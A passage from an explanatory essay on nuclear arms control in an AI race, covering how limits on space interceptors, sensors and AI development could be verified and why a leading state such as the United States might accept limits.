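| Interceptors in orbit | Launches, orbits and the number of satellites | Weapons disguised as ordinary satellites |
| Sensors | The number of radar satellites | Seabed sensors, and how software uses the data |
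| AI development | Large data centres and their power use | What a model is learning, and who has copies |
| Human control of launches | Very little | A change in the launch software |

Interceptors are the easiest to limit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences for 30 years, until the United States withdrew. Satellites could observe most of what the treaty covered.

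Orbiting interceptors are harder to identify, but a large fleet would take time to launch. Covering one missed Russian submarine could take about 12,700 interceptors, or 127 launches if each interceptor weighed a tonne and each rocket carried 100 tonnes. At one launch every two days, the rival would have more than eight months' warning, unless the owner could disguise the satellites. Inspecting satellites before launch would make disguising them much harder, although companies and armed forces would object to showing rivals their designs.

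Limits on sensors are less practical because the same radar satellite can follow tanks, ships or nuclear launchers. States could instead restrict how they use their forces. For instance, the United States might agree to keep its attack submarines out of part of each Russian and Chinese bastion. Russia and China could use their own seabed sensors to check compliance, at least some of the time.

AI development would be the hardest to monitor with confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, which would protect trade and military secrets. They call the idea speculative. Both sides would also have to trust the inspector.

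Tan finds that perfect monitoring would calm a leading state that could see its rivals were years behind. But late in an AI race, a state that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own. He recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the benefits, so that states fear coming second less.

### Why a leading state might accept limits

The strongest reason for the leading country to accept limits is that its rivals' reactions could leave it less safe than limits would, even if its weapons worked as intended. If American sensors and interceptors led China to double its arsenal and keep its missiles ready to launch on warning, the United States would face more warheads and a greater risk of a false alarm.

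Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that no technological advantage lasts long because others copy it or find something better. A leading country that agrees has reason to trade its temporary advantage for lasting restrictions on its rivals, but one that expects AI to widen its lead every year, as Aschenbrenner does, has much less reason to negotiate.

In 1972 both superpowers could see that offensive missiles were cheaper than the defences against them, so neither gave up much by agreeing to limit defences. If AI made interceptors cheaper than missiles, the state with the better AI would no longer have that reason to sign such a treaty. An agreement to limit defences is therefore easier to reach while neither side knows whether the technology will work.

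China would probably want something in return for joining an arms control treaty. It has stayed outside most such agreements, and its stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one. A treaty that only froze all three arsenals would preserve the vulnerability that, by Zhang's account, led China to build more weapons. Limits on American missile defences would address that vulnerability directly. They would also require Washington to bargain over Golden Dome, perhaps when Congress is already reluctant to pay for it.
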